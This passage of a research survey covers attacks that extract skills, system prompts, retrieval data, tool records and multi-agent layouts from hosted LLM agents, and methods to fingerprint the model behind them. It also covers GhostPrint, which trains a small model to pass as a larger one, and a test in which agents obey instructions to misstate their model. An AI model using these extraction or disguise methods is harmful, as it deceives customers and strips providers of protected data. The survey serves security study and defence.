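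The study also casts doubt on using textual similarity to judge whether an outsider has stolen a skill. Tsai and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.054 between structural F1 and the share of checks passed, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.47 to 0.63, so there are too few data to rule out a moderate relationship.

### How much the results vary

The researchers ran the standard attack on Opus 5 in separate experiments, and the results varied widely. In the main experiment, the rebuilt skills led to a 76.4% pass rate on checks. The pass rate was 78.5% with the standard budget in a test of different query budgets, but only 39.5% in the control run for a test of extra defences, well below the 56.6% that GLM-5.3 achieved with no skill. By the formula above, the three runs recovered about 72%, 79% and −62% of the original benefit.

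Tsai and colleagues warn against comparing the control run with the others, because each experiment built its skills afresh. A customer trying to reconstruct the skills would also have to build them afresh and might get the bad set, but it could test the result on its own tasks and discard a poor one. This variation therefore makes the attack less reliable but not harmless.

The variation between runs also makes it hard to tell which parts of the method matter. When ordinary tasks replaced the ones designed to separate rival plans, the pass rate on checks fell from 76.4% to 62.6%. Omitting the final refinement of each file lowered it from 76.4% to 71.4%. Both drops are much smaller than the gap between two runs of the unchanged method.

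Skills were not reliably harder or easier to rebuild when the hidden model was stronger. Skills rebuilt from Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 led to a 74.0% pass rate, close to the result for Opus 5. The skills rebuilt from GPT-5.6 Sol gave no measurable benefit when installed on Opus 5. The share of benefit recovered ranged from 23% to 97% across four kinds of orchestration software.

Evidence from a larger set of hidden programs supports the general idea that a model can infer procedures from behaviour. For Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026), in *RevengeBench*, language models tried to rebuild 75 programs that play five different games. Each model watched a hidden program play, could write opponents to test it, and then submitted its own version. The score measured how far the two programs' moves differed in the same game positions, compared with a simple starting program:

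$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{D_{\min}}{D_0}.$$

Here $D_0$ is the starting program's average distance from the hidden one, and $D_{\min}$ is the lowest average distance the model achieved. The twelve models closed between 34% and 72% of the distance. Even the most successful model closed at least 99% of the distance on only seven of the 75 programs. Writing test opponents helped DeepSeek v4 Pro most and GPT-5 slightly, while two smaller models gained almost nothing on average.

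These games were easier to study than a hosted agent because the hidden programs followed fixed rules and the models could see every position and move. The wide range between models still matters because Daydreaming used a small model to form its hypotheses. Its results may understate what the same approach can achieve with a stronger model.

### Asking for the skill

Most of the other research on stealing skills assumes a less cautious attacker or a more open service. In *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents directly for a skill's text. Their main target was a popular public skill installed in OpenCode, a framework for running agents. On average across five models, plain requests produced the complete text within three tries 48% of the time, and the most effective variation did so 72% of the time.

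Direct requests can therefore recover a skill exactly, which Daydreaming cannot, but they are much easier to recognise. Wang and colleagues built a detector that caught all 120 of their attack requests and raised no false alarms on 120 harmless ones. When Tsai and colleagues tried the same attack on their own guarded services, the input detector rejected 251 of 252 attempts.

*SEEK* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight platforms for scientific research agents, including commercial services with their own private skills. All eight leaked at least one skill, and four leaked every skill tested in response to a single direct request. For more resistant platforms, the SEEK attack stores partial disclosures and uses them to make further requests, over up to 20 rounds. Because these requests seek the protected text, the attack's success is little evidence about whether a skill can be inferred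 from ordinary work.

SEEK met its threshold for success on all 12 skills that Gui and colleagues targeted on two platforms. The evidence is weaker for the six skills on Biomni, a closed platform, because the score there was the agent's own stated confidence in what it had disclosed. On a third platform, with an added confidentiality policy, SEEK extracted one of six skills. The researchers ran each combination of platform, skill and method only once.

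### Learning from traces

With access to traces, the share of the benefit that Daydreaming recovered from Opus 5 rose to 87.0%. Sometimes an outsider doesn't need to choose the tasks. *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) gave agents traces of other agents at work to learn from. The agents gained 44.7% to 67.1% of the original skill's benefit, depending on how they used the traces. This is an easier test than Daydreaming's, because the agents worked in the same task environments that the traces came from.

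In *Agent Skills Matter* (Geng, He and colleagues, 2026), the outsider can choose tasks and see the traces. The paper's method, SigLeak, runs each task twice, once normally and once with an instruction not to use the skill. Differences between the two traces suggest what the skill contributes. The tasks are ordinary, but the method depends on the service showing its traces and letting customers switch off a paid skill.

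Across five kinds of task, SigLeak's reconstructed skills raised the agent's success rate by an average of 6.88 percentage points over its rate with the skill disabled. The original skills raised it by about 9 points, so SigLeak recovered roughly three quarters of their benefit. Skills that a model wrote from the task description alone raised it by 3.25 points, so nearly half of SigLeak's gain may come from general competence and the rest from what the traces revealed.

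SigLeak recovered some details specific to each skill. Geng and colleagues tested it on three skills for working with scientific papers, giving it the same task description each time. Each reconstruction resembled its own original more than it resembled the other two. But the match was far from complete. In the main experiments, F1 for individual behavioural rules averaged 22.8%, compared with 18.3% for guesses from the description.

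When Tsai and colleagues ran SigLeak on their tasks, agents using its skills passed 37% to 48% of checks, a lower rate than with no skill. But on strict success, SigLeak slightly outperformed Daydreaming with Opus 5, by 43.3% to 40.0%. The ranking of the two methods depends on the measure, and the conflict with SigLeak's own results suggests that it also depends heavily on the tasks.

Even an exact copy of a skill may be of limited use without an equally capable agent. In *From Service Access to Capability Theft*, Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave genuine skills to an agent running on a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It passed 30.64% of tasks with the skills and 21.13% without them. The stronger agents that the skills came from averaged 76.10%. The researchers had chosen tasks on which the weaker agent failed even with the skills, so the typical gap is probably smaller.

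They then rewrote the skills to suit the weaker agent, using a successful trace from the stronger one as a guide. Their method, CapaTheft, needed one such trace for each type of task and starting skills obtained by asking. Weaker agents with the rewritten skills passed 71% to 84% of new tasks, depending on the pair of agents.

Much of that improvement did not require the trace. In a separate test on five types of task, the weaker agent's pass rate was 7.01% with no skill. It rose to 43.28% after a stronger model rewrote the skills by studying only the weaker agent's failures. Adding the trace raised it to 71.27%.

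## What do answers reveal about the tools, data and other agents behind them?

An agent's answers also depend on things outside its prompt and skills, such as the databases it searches and, in larger systems, the other agents it works with. An outsider might learn that a tool exists, what its schema is, or what the data behind it contains. In published experiments with benign queries, the data has been the easiest of these to get, because it is what customers come for. A medical assistant that searches past consultations has to pass on some of what they contain, but it can answer every question without revealing the name of its search function or the arguments that function takes.

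### Copying a document store

Many agents answer from a private collection of documents, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program called a retriever compares the customer's question $q$ with every document $d$ in the store $\mathcal{D}$ and selects the $k$ most similar:

$$\mathcal{D}_k(q) = \underset{d \in \mathcal{D}}{\mathrm{top}\text{-}k}\;\, \mathrm{sim}(q, d).$$

The language model reads those documents and writes an answer. The customer sees the answer but not the documents. After $B$ questions, the share of the store that the retriever has selected at least once is

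$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{t=1}^{B} \mathcal{D}_k(q_t)\right|}{|\mathcal{D}|}.$$

According to *LeakDojo* (2026), early attacks on these stores used prompt injection, instructions written to override the provider's own, to make the model repeat retrieved text word for word. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes queries with two parts, one that steers the retriever towards particular documents and one that tells the model to reveal them. The second part is an attempt at direct disclosure, which a filter can look for.

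*Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes IKEA, an attack that leaves out the command. Starting with only the store's topic, IKEA generates natural-sounding questions about related concepts and uses the answers to choose later questions. The researchers tested it with 256 questions on each of five collections, which included medical consultations, legal contracts and material about Harry Potter. A combination of input filters stopped three older attacks completely but barely affected IKEA. Two detectors, adjusted to flag 1% of normal use, caught no more than 3% of IKEA's activity.

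IKEA recovered the meaning of documents better than their wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, its results scored between 0.13 and 0.30 for literal overlap with the original documents and between 0.63 and 0.79 for similarity of meaning. The study's main measure, extraction efficiency, ran from 0.58 to 0.87 without defences. It is the number of different documents extracted divided by the most that the questions could have retrieved, so a high score doesn't mean that most of the store was extracted. In one test, each question retrieved 16 documents. At that rate, 256 questions could retrieve at most 4,096 of the medical collection's roughly 112,000 entries.

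A more practical test is whether the copied knowledge could support a rival service. Wang and colleagues built a substitute store by asking 512 questions about a collection of 1,000 entries on Pokémon, a subject the models knew little about. With the substitute, the models answered 41% to 43% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 3% or less for substitutes built with two older attacks. With the original store, accuracy was 92% to 94% in another of the study's tests, so the abstract seems generous in describing the substitute's performance as close to the original's.

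The same study offers some evidence that benign queries can reveal the topic of an agent's data store. In one experiment, the outsider didn't know the topic and inferred it by comparing the service's answers with those of a model that had no access to the store. For three collections, the inferred topics scored between 0.79 and 1.00 for similarity to the real ones, and IKEA then worked almost as well as when the outsider knew the topic from the start. Learning the topic doesn't reveal the schema of the tool that searches the store.

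An outsider can reach much more of a store by asking more questions. In *Connect the Dots*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a limit of 1,000 natural-looking questions and reached 66.8% coverage on average, and 84.4% at best, across four collections and four language models. Their method, RAGCrawler, maps the facts it has extracted and uses gaps in the map to choose new questions. If the map contains the fixes for two faults in a technical support database but only the symptoms of a third, RAGCrawler asks about the third. Earlier methods based each question mainly on the latest answer, so they drifted off the subject or kept returning to the same documents.

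These coverage figures count every document that the retriever passed to the model, even if nothing from it appeared in the answer, so they are an upper limit on how much of the store the outsider has seen. When Yao and colleagues built a substitute service from what they had collected, its answers scored at most 0.699 for similarity to the original service's.

They also prove that if the outsider always asks the question expected to retrieve the most new documents, expected coverage is at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best possible strategy would achieve with the same number of questions. The proof relies on each question adding less as the outsider's knowledge grows. But a real outsider cannot see which documents the retriever selected, so cannot calculate the expected number of new documents. RAGCrawler estimates this number from the growth of its map, and the guarantee does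 not extend to that estimate.

### When the agent chooses the search

This is harder when an agent has several tools, because the agent chooses the tool and writes its arguments instead of passing the customer's question straight to the data store. It may send a question meant for one database to another, or shorten a detailed description of symptoms to "headache", which retrieves the same few records each time.

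Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, tested whether an outsider who saw only an agent's final answers could still copy the data behind one of its tools. Their method, ToolSiphon, started with a rough description of the target tool's function, like one a provider might advertise. Each agent had ten tools, two of which overlapped with the target in purpose. The target tool held 200 records, and ToolSiphon was allowed 200 questions.

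Across six datasets, ToolSiphon recovered an average of 74.3% of the records with rough descriptions of the other tools and 66.3% without them. A version of IKEA adapted to the same agents recovered 47.0% and 42.2% in the same two settings. With the descriptions, the text ToolSiphon recovered had a literal overlap of 83.2% with the original. This may be partly because some of its requests press the agent for evidence from its sources. An ordinary customer could make such requests, but they come closer to asking for the records themselves than IKEA's questions do.

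Zang and colleagues tested whether a customer could get the same result by asking many ordinary questions. They compared ToolSiphon with three sets of ordinary medical questions, all put to the same agent. A language model imitating normal users wrote one set, and the other two came from public collections, HealthQA and the more expert MedQA.

| Questions | Number asked | Records recovered | Reconstruction score |
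|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated users | 200 | 21% | 6% |
| Imitated users | 1,000 | 33% | 8% |
| HealthQA | 200 | 24% | 21% |
| HealthQA | 1,000 | 39% | 16% |
| MedQA | 200 | 41% | 29% |
| MedQA | 1,000 | 53% | 21% |
| ToolSiphon, other tools described | 200 | 82% | 84% |
| ToolSiphon, other tools not described | 200 | 74% | 73% |

The reconstruction score pairs each original record with at most one recovered record. If there are $N$ originals and $M$ recovered records, and $Q_{ij}$ measures how well a pair matches in wording and meaning, the score is

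$$\frac{2\sum Q_{ij}}{N + M}.$$

Irrelevant and duplicated text increases $M$ without adding to the sum. With 800 more MedQA questions, the outsider recovered more records but also collected more text that didn't belong to the data, which probably explains why the score fell.

Ordinary use therefore reveals a fair amount, and choosing questions based on earlier answers reveals much more. But 200 questions for 200 records is generous. When Zang and colleagues added records but still asked only 200 questions, the share recovered held steady up to 500 records and then declined. Structured databases were harder to copy than document stores, with average reconstruction scores of 64.0% and 83.5% respectively. Tools that took five arguments, or accepted only strict argument types, reduced coverage by about seven percentage points.

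An instruction in the system prompt to refuse extraction attempts lowered the share of records recovered on three datasets, from 82% to 58%, from 59% to 42% and from 74% to 63%. ToolSiphon also worked against private agents with a similar instruction, which the researchers set up on three commercial platforms (GPTs, Coze and Dify).

ToolSiphon obtained only records that the user had permission to see. Any customer could have looked up a single entry, but the provider loses control of the whole collection. However, 56.2% of the 4,626 tools that Zang and colleagues examined in three software ecosystems had no permissions of their own, so a customer might be able to reach everything behind them.

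The experiment shows only that data can be recovered. ToolSiphon started with the information that the target tool existed, and the experiment did not test whether it could recover the tool's name or arguments. About 98% of its questions reached the right tool, but the researchers knew this only because they had instrumented the agent, and a customer would have seen no sign of it.

### Protected records behind a data-analysis agent

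ToolSiphon collects records that the provider was willing to show one at a time. A data-analysis agent may also reveal records that it should withhold. These agents turn a plain-language request into database queries, run them and report the results. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who works out one person's tax by subtracting regional totals, just as an outsider could work out the professor's salary.

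The tests covered four open-source systems (DeepAnalyze, DataInterpreter, LAMBDA and DB-GPT) and two commercial ones, Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery agent. In one group of tests, the user sent a series of queries that the rules allowed individually. This succeeded in 8% to 44% of tests on the open-source systems, 12% on BigQuery and none on Databricks. In the other group, the user stated a goal and left the agent to plan the queries. This succeeded in 20% to 40% of tests on the open-source systems, 12% on BigQuery and 4% on Databricks. Each system had 25 tests of each kind, so BigQuery's 12% means three successes and Databricks's 4% means one.

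DB-GPT's success rate varied considerably with the language model. For user-planned queries, it was 44% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the agent planned the queries, it was 40% with DeepSeek and between 4% and 8% with the three other models. Both rates stayed above zero with every model.

For these rates, the study counted any unauthorised effect as a success, a looser standard than correctly calculating a protected value. The tests also exploited a second weakness, that agents often connect to the database through a shared account with more access than the user should have. Some successes may have come from that excess access rather than from combining permitted answers. The researchers also wrote the requests using the databases' real table and column names, so the results don't show whether an outsider could infer a schema. They assumed the attacker was a company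 employee, who might well know the schema already.

Subtraction is only one way of combining answers. In *SAFENLIDB*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified nine patterns of unsafe requests, including searches that narrow step by step and questions about the highest or lowest value in a group. They built 540 test conversations around these patterns. In their main example, a school forbids anyone to see students' names together with their learning disabilities. An agent can refuse a direct request for both and still answer separate questions that let the user match one to the other.

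### Facts divided among several agents

A protected fact may also be split among several agents, none of which has enough information to recognise it. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) describes a hypothetical company where one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has records of what each customer bought and a third handles insurance claims. Someone who questioned all three could work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought equipment to monitor his heart.

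The researchers built 119 scenarios of this kind, with both sensitive and harmless facts to infer. The attacker was a language model, Qwen3-32B. The researchers gave it a correct plan for each scenario, so it never had to work out which agent to ask for what. The results are therefore close to an upper limit on leakage, and they do not show that an attacker could discover the agents or how their data is laid out.

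With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, agents running on Qwen3-32B prevented the sensitive inference in 31.1% of scenarios, those on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 34.1% and those on GPT-5 in 70.5%. The Qwen and Gemini agents seem not to have distinguished sensitive inferences from harmless ones, since Qwen's allowed 68.9% of both kinds and Gemini's allowed 65.9% of both.

Patil and colleagues then gave the agents a list of sensitive combinations and a record of earlier queries. This raised GPT-5's blocking rate to 92.1% with no loss of harmless answers, but Qwen's stayed at about 30%. Asking agents to estimate what the questioner already knew raised the rate to between 89% and 97% for all three models, though Qwen and Gemini blocked harmless requests more often. When agents shared their histories and any one of them could veto an answer, they blocked 86% to 90% of sensitive inferences and allowed 66%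 to 70% of harmless ones.

### The layout of a multi-agent system

Some products use several agents to answer a request without the customer knowing. The first agent receives the request, each agent passes its work to the next, and the customer sees only what the last one returns. The provider hides the number of agents and how they are connected, along with each agent's instructions and tools.

MASLEAK, an attack from a different team, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, recovers much of this, but not with benign queries. It started with a general description of the system's task and sent requests crafted to make each agent state its own configuration. The researchers break the chance of success for one agent into three factors:

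$$P(\text{extract}) = P(\text{reach}) \times P(\text{leak}) \times P(\text{retain}).$$

The request has to reach the agent, the agent has to disclose the information, and every later agent has to keep it in the text it passes on. Attacks designed for a single agent address only the disclosure step. Four of these attacks recovered almost nothing when the researchers adapted them to multi-agent systems.

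The main tests used 810 synthetic applications built on four language models. All the scores below run from 0 to 1.

| What MASLEAK recovered | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents (F1) | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Connections between agents (similarity) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| System prompts (similarity) | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
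| System prompts (complete text) | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Tools (correctly identified) | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.44 |

The abstract gives success rates of 87% for prompts and task instructions and 92% for architecture. The 87% appears to be GPT-4o's average similarity score for the two kinds of instruction. The share of system prompts recovered in full was 72% for GPT-4o and lower for the other models.

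Tools were the hardest part to recover. In most failures, MASLEAK extracted nothing about the tool. When it did extract something, it identified the tool correctly at least 93% of the time. This is good evidence that an outsider can learn that a tool exists by getting agents to disclose it. The evidence that an outsider can recover a tool's schema is weaker, because the score measures only whether MASLEAK identified the tool, with no separate score for the tool's arguments.

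MASLEAK usually needed fewer than ten queries. Wang and colleagues report that it also worked on three applications they had published on Coze and ten existing ones built with CrewAI, a framework for multi-agent systems. The models date from 2024, so the scores may not hold for current models.

An ordinary customer task gives the agents no reason to describe themselves, and the last agent may remove any sign of how the others divided the work. If a team of six agents always answers as a single agent would, an observer cannot distinguish the two using benign queries. The same is true of skills that behave alike.

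## Can users tell which model runs behind an agent?

Two agents with the same instructions, tools and data will still answer somewhat differently if they run on different language models. Most fingerprinting methods rely on these differences. Researchers build a classifier from the replies of known models, then use it to predict which model an unknown service runs on.

In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked models to pick a colour of the rainbow. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash chose red in all 20 trials, while GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 chose blue in all 20. One answer therefore narrows these four models to two, and other questions can distinguish those two.

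To combine the answers, Yan and colleagues estimate the probability $\hat P_{m,i}(x)$ that model $m$ picks option $x$ on question $i$. They then choose the model that makes the observed answers $x_1, \dots, x_N$ most likely:

$$\hat m = \arg\max_m \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat P_{m,i}(x_i).$$

Adding 1 to every count prevents a single unexpected answer from ruling a model out. With seven colours and 20 trials, a model that always chose red gets a probability of 21/27 for red, and a model that never chose it gets 1/27. An answer of "red" is then 21 times as likely from the first model as from the second. If the answers are independent, each further question multiplies the odds again, so a few questions can be enough to tell the models apart.

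Among 25 models, this method identified the right one 91.7% of the time with five questions and 99.0% with ten. Random guessing would be right 4% of the time. Closely related models were among the hardest to tell apart. With ten questions, for example, the classifier mistook Grok 4.5 for Grok 4.6 in 6% of trials.

Asking a model for its name works much less well. When Yan and colleagues asked each of the 25 models ten times, only 8% of the replies named the exact model, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered GPT-4o mini every time. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found the same problem in older models and traced it mainly to training on text written by other companies' models. A provider can also put a false name in the system prompt.

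### What a match can establish

A match may show only that a service uses a model from a particular family, such as Google's Gemma. Stronger evidence may identify the exact version, or even the provider's system prompt and settings. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), a study of coding agents, also distinguishes the model behind a deployed service from the model that handled a particular request, and warns that evidence about one does not prove what the other is.

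The evidence also depends on the tester's access. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) calls fingerprinting active when the tester chooses the queries and passive when the tester can only observe. It calls fingerprinting blind when the tester cannot see the model's replies, only their effects, such as the requests an agent sends to a website. A customer of a hosted agent has more access than a passive or blind tester because they can choose the tasks and read the answers.

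Finally, closed-set methods assume that the right model is on their list, so they always name one from it. Open-set methods can reject the whole list, which matters to a customer because a provider may use a model that nobody has fingerprinted yet.

### From fixed queries to questions that suit the service

LLMmap introduced active fingerprinting for applications built on language models. Its creators began with about 50 candidate queries and looked for two properties. Replies should differ as much as possible between versions $v$ and $v'$, but as little as possible when one version runs under different configurations $s$ and $s'$. If $d$ is the distance between two replies, a good query $q$ therefore has a high value of the first quantity and a low value of the second:

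$$\mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\left[d\big(v(q), v'(q)\big)\right], \qquad \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\left[d\big(s(v(q)), s'(v(q))\big)\right].$$

The candidate queries included questions about the model's origins and requests that a safety-trained model should refuse, since models word their refusals differently. A search then selected eight queries that worked well together. Pasquini and colleagues trained a small neural network on replies from simulated applications with 60 system prompts and a range of settings. Using the eight queries, the network identified the correct model version out of 42 more than 95% of the time. An open-set variant converts the replies into a list of numbers and finds the nearest entry in a database, so testers can add new models without retraining.

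Many hosted services would now block some of those queries. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) ran LLMmap's eight queries through filters like those providers use. One filter flagged three of them as prompt injection, and another flagged four as attempts to get around safety training. A third filter, which checks whether a query suits the service's purpose, rejected 92% of them across 18 services.

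Unfamiliar system prompts also reduced LLMmap's accuracy. In the same study, it identified the right model in 36.6% of cases when its reference replies all came from one general-purpose prompt, and in 57.4% when they came from many prompts and the list of candidates was shortened to 12. These figures come from researchers with a competing method, and the models differ from those in the original test, so the system prompts may not explain the whole drop.

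Li and colleagues' own method, AdaptPrint, uses benign queries. It sends each service a question in that service's field, such as a medical question for a medical assistant, and then one follow-up. Each candidate model answers the same question, continues the service's answer from several points partway through, and answers the follow-up with the earlier exchange as context. AdaptPrint compares all this text with the service's responses for meaning and shared word sequences, and picks the candidate with the highest total similarity.

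Testers can work around the hidden system prompt by having each candidate model continue the first half of the service's answer. That half already reflects the provider's instructions, while the question alone gives no information about them. A candidate that is the same model as the target should therefore continue the answer in much the same way.

Li and colleagues tested 12 target models under 18 system prompts, with 27 candidates to choose from. One question and its follow-up identified the model in 56% to 66% of cases. Three questions with their follow-ups, six queries in all, raised this to 80.6% and put the right model among the top five in 92.1% of cases. The topic filter rejected only three of AdaptPrint's 54 questions.

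The best older method in the comparison, from *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reached 48.1%. It measures how a model's replies change when some words in a query change. Shao and colleagues argue that a model's replies lose much of the information in its weights, which would help explain why methods with access to the weights are more reliable.

AdaptPrint can also return no answer if its two best candidates score almost equally. A stricter threshold rejects more unknown models but also discards more correct identifications. The method assumes that one model handles the whole session, so it may not work on a service that divides requests among several models. Li and colleagues report a test on a commercial platform, using a Python chatbot on Poe whose maker had disclosed that it ran on GPT-4o mini. AdaptPrint identified the model correctly with two queries, which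 is encouraging but is only one case.

### Products built on another company's model

A company may also train an existing model further and sell the result under a new name. Li and colleagues tried AdaptPrint on two specialised models built from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The method identified the original Llama model in 8 of 12 trials.

In the best-known recent case, a developer identified the model from leaked metadata rather than by fingerprinting its answers. In March 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, the developer found out within hours by routing Cursor's network traffic through a program on their own computer and reading the model's identifier in a request.

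Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi. In eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor executive says that only about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model went into the Kimi base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. The two Llama models in AdaptPrint's test had received a much lighter form of training, so their results are weak evidence of whether fingerprinting would have recognised Kimi in Composer 2.

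Cursor had a commercial reason to develop its own model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* notes that the company competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models. Cursor's Composer 2 cost $0.50 per million input tokens, a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Configurations of one model

Two services can run the same model and still behave differently because they use different system prompts or temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. One provider may also use quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory. LLMmap is designed to ignore such differences, which suits a developer looking for stolen copies of a model, but not a regulator checking whether a provider still uses the configuration that was audited.

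*FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) asks models to write random sequences of two symbols, which language models do badly. For most pairs of symbols, the model gave both options similar probabilities (within a factor of two) at fewer than a quarter of the steps, so its biases affect the sequence more than chance does. FLIPS calculates 57 statistics for each sequence, 31 of them from a standard suite for testing random number generators, and a classifier uses them to match the sequence to a known configuration.

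The test covered 237 configurations of 25 open models. FLIPS identified the right configuration 60.1% of the time with eight queries, 76.6% with 32 and 82.6% with 64. A version of LLMmap that the researchers retrained for the task never exceeded 33.4%, though they gave it at most eight queries. FLIPS almost always identified the underlying model. It mostly confused configurations of the same model, especially ones that differed in system prompt or quantization. It recognised a prompt that gave the model a conservative persona in 57% of samples, one that gave it a liberal persona in 55%, and one that encouraged harmful behaviour in 86%.

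System prompts therefore measurably affect the output even on a task unrelated to their content. But FLIPS can only use this effect to identify a prompt it already has on file, and it cannot work out what an unfamiliar prompt contains.

FLIPS also often fails to detect new configurations. When Richardeau and colleagues left 10% of the configurations out of the reference set, FLIPS flagged 41% of the samples from those configurations as new. Only 23% of its flags were correct, and the rest were on samples from configurations in the reference set. For 91% of the samples from new configurations, the closest known match differed in just one respect, such as the temperature. FLIPS would often miss one small change to an audited system.

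### Identifying agents from what they do

The Shibboleth study, from November 2026, identifies agents that attack computer systems. The defender cannot question these agents or read their messages, so Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that seem to hold something valuable, such as login credentials, and require visitors to supply information to get it. Some decoys require the visitor to name its model. Others require a written explanation, such as a record of a planned change, and a classifier compares its style with that of text from known models.

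An agent's stated name and its writing style together identified the right model among 15 candidates in 90% to 92% of attacks on the decoys that collected both. The name alone did so in 84% to 90% of attacks, and writing style alone did so in 36% to 54%, depending on the decoy and on whether the classifier had seen the type of task and the agent's software before. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

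These agents named their underlying models far more reliably than the models in the *CAPTA* test named themselves, possibly because the software running an agent tells the model what it is. The researchers also filtered the names heavily, discarding placeholders and retired models and taking the first plausible name that remained. Agents often gave several names in one attack, and nearly half of the 16,925 names in the study were wrong.

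An agent usually misnames its model if the attacker tells it to lie. In a separate test, Pasquini and colleagues instructed six models to give a false name. The models obeyed in 92% of attacks, so the name was right in only 8%. Writing style still identified the model in 77% of cases, compared with 81% without the instruction. A model can apparently hide its name when told to without changing its writing style much.

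The study also identified the orchestration software, which it calls the harness. Harnesses differ in whether they hide passwords from the model, how long they wait for a slow command, and whether they run several tool calls at once. Fixed rules based only on such differences picked the correct harness out of four in 92% of attacks. One of the four, Claude Code, ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the test cannot fully separate that harness from the model.

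A classifier that relies on writing style can only identify models it was built to recognize, but a name can reveal a model that nobody expected. In a small deployment on the open internet, a decoy identified an attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own agent software. Neither the model nor the software had been part of the tests.

Websites can use similar methods on the agents that visit them. Yan and colleagues designed their multiple-choice questions for sites to present in place of a CAPTCHA. Across four agent programs and seven models, they identified the model from 30 answers 99.7% of the time. A provider that hides its model from customers may therefore still reveal it to any site its agent visits.

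### Making one model pass for another

A provider that charges for a large model but serves a small one could train the small one to pass a customer's fingerprinting test, as Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) show in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*. Their method, GhostPrint, first trains the small model on the large model's replies to the kind of queries that such a test uses. The small model then writes several replies to each query, and GhostPrint trains it further on the reply to each that a copy of the test rates as most like the large model's. Training changes only a small add-on to the model's weights, which keeps the cost low.

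The table shows how often LLMmap accepted each model as the large one and what share of school maths problems the disguised and genuine models solved.

| Small model posing as large model | Small model, unchanged | Small model, disguised | Genuine large model | Maths: disguised | Maths: genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B as 7B | 12% | 95% | 92% | 8.7% | 49.6% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as 7B | 4% | 76% | 81% | 55.8% | 72.9% |
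| Phi-3 mini as medium | 6% | 80% | 91% | 78.0% | 85.5% |

The disguised Gemma model passed slightly more often than the real one. The disguise did not make any of the small models much better at maths, so a customer paying for the large model would get a small model's work.

LLMmap was harder to fool when a model imitated one from another family, and it accepted those disguises in 0% and 6% of trials. But a different classifier, which learns each model's style from ordinary conversations, accepted them in 95% and 97%. A third test, which compares the overall distribution of replies, accepted disguises within a family in 23% to 60% of trials. Not all of those acceptances were due to the disguise, because the test also accepted two of the three small models in at least a third of trials when they were unchanged.

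Zhang and colleagues also explain mathematically why a limited test is easier to fool. Let $W$ be a weight matrix in the large model, $W'$ its counterpart in the small one, and $AB$ the add-on, whose rank $r$ limits how much it can change. If $x$ represents a query drawn from the test, the best possible add-on satisfies

$$\inf_{A,B}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert Wx - (W' + AB)x \rVert^2\right] \le \lVert W - W' \rVert^2 \sum_{i=r+1}^{d} \lambda_i.$$

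The values $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ measure how much the test's queries vary in each of $d$ directions. The sum leaves out the $r$ largest. If the queries are much alike, the remaining values are close to zero and the small model can imitate the large one almost perfectly on the test. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a small enough add-on can't make the two match on every possible input. Both results apply to a single weight matrix, so they are only a guide to how a whole model behaves.

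The study of unofficial resellers treated a failed fingerprint as evidence of substitution, not proof. GhostPrint shows that a pass doesn't prove the model is genuine either, at least when the provider can predict what sort of queries the customer will send. A short, published list of queries is the easiest to prepare for. Varied questions from the customer's own work should be harder, although the classifier that used ordinary conversations was also easy to fool. GhostPrint's experiments used small models from 2024 and did not include AdaptPrint, FLIPS or *CAPTA*, so nobody yet knows how easily those could be fooled. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* mentions an alternative that relies on cryptographic records of how a service handled a request instead of the model's style.

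Customers can also measure the quality of the work directly. A small set of maths problems would have exposed the disguised Gemma model, which solved fewer than a fifth as many as the real one. The disguised Phi-3 model was only 7.5 percentage points behind, so a customer would need many more answers to be confident there was a difference.

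## How many answers does a reconstruction need?

The number of answers an outsider needs to identify an agent's model, or to rebuild its prompt or skill, depends on how many possibilities they start with and how much each answer narrows them down.

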